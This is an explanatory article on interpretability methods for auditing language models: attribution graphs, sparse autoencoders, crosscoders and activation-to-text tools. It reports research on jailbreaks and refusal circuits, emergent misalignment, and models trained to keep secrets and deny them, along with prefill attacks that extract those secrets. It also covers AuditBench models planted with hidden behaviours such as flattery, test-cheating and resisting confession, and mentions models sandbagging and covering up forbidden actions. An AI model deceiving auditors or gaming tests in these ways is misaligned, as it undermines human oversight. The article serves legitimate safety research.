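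Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software next prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With Anthropic's default settings, this typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can still remain, so the researcher usually groups latents with similar meanings.

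The last step is to test the graph by intervention, because the transcoders may produce the right output in a different way from the model. Hanna and colleagues found latents for Texas in the Dallas graph and latents for California in the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the strengths of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original strengths. The most likely next word changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which had a probability of 0.30, while the probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09.

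This is good evidence that the latents represent the state and can control the answer. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on them, because transcoder strengths are never negative and the intervention was very strong. The graph also has direct routes from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Setting the Texas latents to zero would better test how much those routes can do alone.

Researchers can run all these steps on Gemma 2 2B with circuit-tracer, using a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, or on Neuronpedia without writing code. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes.

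### What makes a graph smaller

Smaller graphs are easier to read, and McDougall and colleagues found that CLTs produced smaller ones than single-layer transcoders. They compared the two on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, using a prompt that ends partway through an acronym, "The National Data Authority (N". For any number of nodes, the CLT's graph accounted for more of the total influence on the output. Skip connections increased this share for both types and improved reconstruction at the same L0. The published curves cover only this prompt, though the team says CLTs generally gave sparser graphs.

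*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial", but results on other models are less favourable. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues measured the replacement score, which is the share of influence that passes from the prompt to the output through latents instead of error nodes. On GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error but usually lowered the replacement score, except in very sparse transcoders. The researchers suspect that skip connections carry errors from one layer into the next. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, skip connections seemed to help somewhat. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without skip connections, so it would be sensible to try both on the prompt in question.

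The review also found that CLTs generally outperformed single-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically. So single-layer transcoders are a reasonable substitute for models that have no CLT. The review advises against choosing very sparse transcoders to get a small graph, because starting with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph needs and then pruning gave better results.

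A smaller graph can also be misleading. A LessWrong post cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026) argues that training encourages CLTs to learn unfaithful circuits. For example, a model might compute Texas at layer 10 and use it to compute Austin at layer 20, but a single CLT latent for Dallas at layer 5 could write both results directly into those layers' outputs. The sparsity penalty would favour this circuit because it needs fewer active latents, and the graph would then omit the step from Texas to Austin.

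### Removing a gender shortcut from a classifier

Before these methods existed, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits with ordinary SAEs, including Gemma Scope's for Gemma 2 2B. It used gradients to estimate how much altering each latent would change the output, much as attribution patching does. A single gradient underestimated the effects in early layers, so the paper averaged gradients at ten points between the original and altered values. It then kept the latents and connections with the largest estimated effects.

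Their first test was whether the model chose the right verb after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". About 500 nodes accounted for most of Gemma's performance, while around 50,000 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison favours the SAEs because some of the 500 nodes were SAE errors, each a whole list of numbers. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The "neurons" also included individual numbers in the residual stream, which have no special role in the computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be sparse too.

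The second test was the profession classifier that Marks cited in his defence of interpretable methods. The researchers trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly by gender alone. They found 46 latents that influenced its answers, examined what activated each one, and judged 43 to be irrelevant to profession. They switched off those 43 and retrained the classifier on the same biased data. The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

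| Gemma 2 2B classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random latents off | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| 43 chosen latents off | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| 43 chosen latents off, then retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Concept-based classifier without SAEs | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

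The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer used gender. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers never used labels that separated gender from profession.

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later tested deleting gendered words instead of using the SAE method. It used Pythia 70M, the smaller of the two models in the original study. Deleting the words gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for the SAE method. The post suggests trying the SAE method on lie detectors or on separating what people want from what only looks good to them.

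Removing a bias can also damage the model's ability to recognise the group concerned. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B. Switching off latents chosen for their effect on the output reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still tell which group a name suggested. For stereotypes about education, choosing latents by correlation worked better than choosing them by effect.

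An attribution graph can also show where a bias comes from. *Micro-experiment* traced why Gemma 2 2B writes "man" or "woman". Among the latents that most strongly activated the "woman" output latent, gender-related ones supplied 73.8% of the activation, compared with 28.8% for "man". Steering the female-related latents to −0.1 times their strength changed the output from "woman" to "man", but steering the male-related ones to −1 times their strength did not produce a female noun. This suggests that the model treats people as male by default in English, but the experiment was small.

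### Refusal, jailbreaks and hallucination

There is much less circuit research on refusal and jailbreaks. Hanna and colleagues noted in November 2025 that researchers had published case studies but no systematic study. This may be partly because the tools work best on small models. Lindsey and colleagues found that the mechanisms in such models were often less interesting than those Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

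*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) attempted a larger study on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Because of limited memory, its main analysis covered only the first six of the model's 32 layers. Studies of other Llama and Gemma models have usually steered refusal near the middle layers, so its attribution graphs could easily have missed the decision to refuse.

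The study later added transcoders for all 32 layers, but training them was difficult. At layer 0, 99.29% of the latents never fired, and an average token activated only 2.7 latents. Removing the sparsity penalty from most early layers solved this, but then nothing in training encouraged those latents to be sparse. Each transcoder also had only 4,096 latents, no more than the length of its input activation, while Gemma Scope's narrowest have 16,384. The study's graphs are therefore probably much harder to interpret than those from the released suites.

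*CRaFT* (May 2026) uses cross-layer transcoders to choose refusal latents by their place in a circuit. But the best evidence about the refusal circuit in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B is still Yeo and colleagues' finding that suppressing harm latents weakens refusal latents. They did not use attribution graphs, which could show the steps between the two and suggest other routes to a refusal.

For hallucination, the closest equivalent comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who found that raising the activation of a latent for unknown names can reduce later attention to the name. An ordinary attribution graph would leave out this effect because it holds attention fixed.

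Other researchers use graphs to detect mistakes without interpreting each latent. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses Gemma Scope's transcoders to apply a similar idea to code written by the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It skips prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the graphs manageable. Many jailbreak prompts are longer than that, so a monitor based on this method would need a more efficient way to build graphs.

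### Where the graphs fall short

Fixed attention is a serious limitation for safety work. A graph can show information travelling from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "bomb". A jailbreak might work by directing attention elsewhere, in which case the graph would show a weaker harm signal but not what weakened it. OpenMOSS has developed a method that also traces attention, and Neuronpedia added it to its graph tool in 2026.

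Error nodes have no incoming connections, so researchers can't trace them any further back. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) simplified graphs about US state capitals by grouping related latents. According to Neuronpedia, the simplified graphs had a replacement score of about 0.54, so nearly half of the influence passed through error nodes. If the decision to refuse were hidden in the error nodes of a refusal graph, the rest of the graph could still look like a complete explanation. Researchers should therefore check the replacement score before interpreting a graph.

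Each graph also explains only one prediction on one prompt. For example, Lindsey and colleagues note that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Transcoders break this structure into separate latents for particular combinations of numbers, so a graph of one sum looks like a lookup table.

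Ameisen and colleagues found that the fixed connections between transcoder latents, which were meant to reveal general rules, were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt. Many pairs of latents appear connected because their directions overlap, even if they are rarely active together. The team still used the fixed connections to study how the model adds small numbers.

The alternative is to compare graphs from many prompts, which takes a lot of work because people usually label and group the latents by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do this instead, and reports useful labels on a limited set of tasks in one model. Its grouping method ignores each latent's layer, position in the prompt and connections to other latents, so it could group a latent that fires on "bomb" with one that fires at the end of the prompt, just before the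 model refuses.

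## Auditing models that have been trained further

An attribution graph starts from a prompt on which the model does something worth explaining. An auditor who wants to know how finetuning changed a Llama or Gemma model often doesn't have such a prompt. The finetuned model may flatter its users, favour one country in political discussions or cheat on programming tasks, but only in situations the auditor hasn't thought to test. Its answers to questions about these behaviours may also be false denials.

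In principle, SAEs suit auditing because they don't need labelled examples of the behaviour the auditor is looking for. To test whether they work, researchers plant a behaviour or a secret in a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

### Comparing a finetuned model with the original

The auditor runs the original and the finetuned model on the same few hundred prompts and encodes both sets of activations with one released SAE. Both models should read exactly the same text, including the same replies. If each model wrote its own replies, many latents would differ just because the words did. The auditor then ranks the latents by how much they changed:

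Δᵢ = average strength of latent i in the finetuned model − average strength in the original

The decoder is linear, so multiplying each latent's direction by its Δᵢ and adding the results gives the average difference between the two reconstructions. The ranking therefore splits the overall shift into parts that a person can read. Here is an invented example:

| What the latent seems to stand for | Original | Finetuned | Change |
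|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service replies | 0.2 | 3.1 | +2.9 |
| Praise for a product | 0.1 | 1.4 | +1.3 |
| Warnings about risks | 1.8 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Full stops | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 |

The first row may only mean that the training data came from a shop. The next two suggest that the model now promotes products and leaves out their dangers. The auditor can test this by asking about ladders or painkillers, and can also test the praise latent by steering. If raising the latent in the original model makes it promote products, the latent can cause the behaviour. If switching the latent off in the finetuned model stops the promotion, the finetuned model depends on that latent to promote products.

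This comparison can miss some changes because the SAE learned its directions before the finetuning. If the finetuning created a new direction, the SAE can only spread it over existing latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. An auditor should therefore compute the fraction of variance unexplained on both models. If it is clearly higher on the finetuned model, part of the change is in the reconstruction error, which the ranking doesn't cover.

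### Misaligned persona latents

The best-known result from this method concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way have written about taking over the world and chosen Hitler as an ideal dinner guest.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the activity of SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after finetuning on one kind of bad answer. Several latents that seemed to represent characters, including a toxic one, became more active. OpenAI calls these "misaligned persona" features and concludes that they mediate emergent misalignment. On this account, the finetuning strengthens a bad character that the model already represents, and that character then affects its answers on other subjects.

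Outside researchers can't read GPT-4o's activations, but a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program partly reproduced the result on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The project's post, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), presents only initial results because the researchers stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work. They released their SAEs, including one on Neuronpedia with 131,072 latents for layer 7 of the Llama chat model, so Llama users are no longer limited to Goodfire's SAE for layer 19.

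An auditor should also look at the latents at the bottom of the ranking. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* tested the 1,000 lowest-ranked latents in the misaligned models, one at a time, by adding each latent's direction on every token at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. Raising several of these latents brought the models back to acceptable behaviour, so the finetuning had apparently weakened something helpful as well as strengthening something harmful.

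Persona latents don't reveal every kind of bad training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code in two ways. LoRA produced broad misalignment and moved the activations towards the misaligned persona. Full finetuning, which changes all the weights, produced no broad misalignment and moved the activations in the opposite direction. The persona direction tracked the broad behaviour in both cases, but a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves well would pass an audit that checked only this direction.

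### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

One way around the blind spot is to train a new crosscoder on the same layer of both models. Each latent then has a single strength and two decoder directions, one for each model:

x̂_base = Σ fᵢ dᵢ_base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ fᵢ dᵢ_chat + b_chat

If a latent's base direction has a length close to zero, the latent seems to represent something that exists only in the chat model. Early crosscoders had many such latents, which looked like a list of what chat training had added.

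*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of these latents were not really specific to chat. The cause was the sparsity penalty, known as L1, which charges for each latent's strength times the lengths of its directions:

penalty = λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖)

This penalty can mislead because it shortens every direction and can shorten a weak one to zero. Suppose λ is 2, and a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 1 to the base model's. With the strength fixed at 1, a direction of length n for a true vector of length c gives a loss of (c − n)² + 2n, which is lowest when n = c − 1. The chat direction therefore has length 2 and the base direction has length 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the concept is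 also present in the base model at a third of the strength.

The penalty also does not favor shared latents over separate ones. If a concept adds a vector of length 2 in both models, the penalty is λ(2 + 2) for one shared latent and 2λ + 2λ for two separate latents, one for each model. Because these are equal, the crosscoder may learn a "chat-only" latent and represent the same concept in the base model with other latents.

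To find these cases, the researchers measured how strongly each latent's chat direction appeared in the base model relative to the chat model, separately for the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors. They counted a latent as truly specific to chat only if this ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstructions and below 0.2 for the errors. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test.

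The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents but does not penalize how strongly they activate. A shared latent counts once toward that limit, while two separate latents would count twice, so training favors shared latents. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test. At every cut-off the researchers tried, its top 3,176 latents also included more genuine chat-only ones than the L1 crosscoder's did.

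A crosscoder takes much more work than a released SAE because the auditor has to train one for each pair of models. The extra work may be worthwhile for an important model that many people will use. For a quick look at a finetuned Gemma, most auditors will start with the released SAE.

### Plain activation differences

A still simpler method uses no dictionary. The auditor subtracts the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, averages the differences over unrelated text, and examines the resulting vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the first few tokens of random text were enough. When they steered the finetuned model by adding the average difference to its activations, it wrote text resembling its finetuning data. A language model acting as an auditor, when given the differences,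 identified the subject of the finetuning significantly more accurately than auditors that could only prompt the finetuned model.

If finetuning made one large change, an SAE adds little beyond this vector. An SAE should help more when there are several changes, because the average blends them into one direction, while the SAE may separate them.

Test models with planted behaviours can make tools that read activations look better than they would on a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident. A model trained only on examples of one narrow subject may carry traces of that subject even when processing unrelated text, such as a recipe. Mixing the same examples into a large and varied training set leaves much fainter traces.

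### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secret-keeping model. They chose to train chat models for which others had already released SAEs, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B.

- The Taboo model, a finetuned Gemma, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data.
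- The User Gender model, also a Gemma, answers health and lifestyle questions as if it knew that the user was, say, a woman, but denies knowing.
- The Side Constraint model, a Llama, receives an extra instruction in base64, such as to reply in Polish. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it.

For the two Gemma models, the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier draft they had not done this, and methods that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word.

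A smaller language model played the auditor and had to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without extra evidence from a tool. For the SAE tool, the researchers scored each latent like this:

score = average strength on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all tokens on which the latent fires)

The second factor favours rare latents. A latent with an average strength of 6 that fires on half of all tokens scores 6 × 0.69, or about 4. One with an average strength of 2 that fires on one token in ten thousand scores 2 × 9.2, or about 18. An auditor can compute this score for a finetuned model without access to the original. The auditor model then received either descriptions of the top latents or the tokens closest to their directions.

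On ordinary prompts, evidence from the SAEs and from the logit lens helped the auditor in most settings. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations directly into predicted tokens. As a control, the researchers took the same kinds of evidence from the original models. This didn't help with the Gemma secrets and sometimes misled the auditor. It helped slightly with the Llama secret, because the original Llama could already decode some base64. The useful evidence in the Gemma models therefore came from the finetuning. Tokens worked better than descriptions of latents, probably because the secrets were single words or simple facts and the descriptions were broader.

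The second set of prompts consisted of direct requests for the secret, which the models usually refused. The best methods for these prompts needed no access to activations. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a related attack, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. These attacks had success rates above 90% for the gender and the hidden instruction. SAEs and the logit lens still improved on the prompts and replies alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that point. An auditor should therefore apply an SAE while the model is using the secret.

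Almost no method worked on the Taboo model when the researchers questioned it directly, because its training had strongly suppressed the English word. Prefilling worked better when they asked for the word in another language.

Anyone who can run an SAE on a model can also prefill its replies, meaning write their opening words, since both require control over how the model runs. Prefilling takes only minutes, so it should be tried first. The experiment doesn't prove that prefilling would work on a model that hides its secret better. The secrets in the experiment came from a single round of finetuning, and a determined developer could also train the model to resist prefilling.

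### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, that includes such resistance. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

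The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

The SAE tool used Goodfire's SAE for layer 50. It recorded activations on 50 general questions and listed the 50 strongest latents on each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. Goodfire had removed harmful latents, but these mostly concerned graphic crimes, so their absence probably made little difference here.

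| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with varied prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| User's side of the conversation, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

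The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. As a group, the five tools that read or changed activations were most useful on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with no tool.

The SAE did help in one case. A model trained on documents had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Without tools, the agent found this in 1 run out of 16. With the SAE, it noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, kept asking about policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. The agent's questions followed so directly from the latents that luck is an unlikely explanation, although one improvement of this size could occur by chance among 56 models.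 Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to 14 successes, and prefilling with varied prompts led to 15.

In another case, the target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE output included the right evidence, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap. Part of this gap should close as agents improve, and a human auditor might have followed the clue.

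The benchmark doesn't show how useful SAEs are in audits, because its SAE tool examined only the finetuned model. The tool listed the strongest latents, many of which would be just as strong in the original Llama. An auditor with the original model could subtract those and examine the rest, as in the persona work. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on all 56 models, though everything it requires is public.

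There is also some evidence against relying on prompting alone. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. A model that hides an ability need not mention it in any reply, but the AuditBench models were trained to display their behaviours, so good questions can reveal them.

### Translating activations into text

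Activation oracles are among the newer tools that compete directly with SAEs. They return words instead of numbered latents that someone still has to interpret.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, keep the basic idea of an autoencoder but replace the list of latents with a written description. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation:

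x → description → x̂

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make x̂ close to x. The description has to contain the information, so it tends to become more informative as training continues. Unlike an SAE, this method isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. A sentence can also express how several concepts relate, which a list of active latents can't.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark that required agents to fully investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the method did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The team has released trained versions for popular open models, and Neuronpedia has a section for them.

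The main weakness is that training doesn't require a description to be true, only to help the reconstructor, and a fluent sentence with a wrong detail may do that almost as well as a correct one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings on Claude with other methods. An SAE latent can also have a misleading label, but its activity is a fixed function of the activation, and anyone can look up other text on which the latent fires. Their tool also takes far more computation than an SAE, because describing a single activation means generating text with a model as large as the one under study.

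The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, takes much less work. It estimates how a change at a middle layer would on average affect the model's later output, and uses this to read an activation as a set of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the text on which these estimates are noisy. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The lens is a single matrix for each layer, so it is about as easy to use as the logit lens. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

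Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on understanding models completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

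Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on auditing. The first is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The second is that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating afterwards, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model represented when it acted, which its own account may not reveal.

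Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
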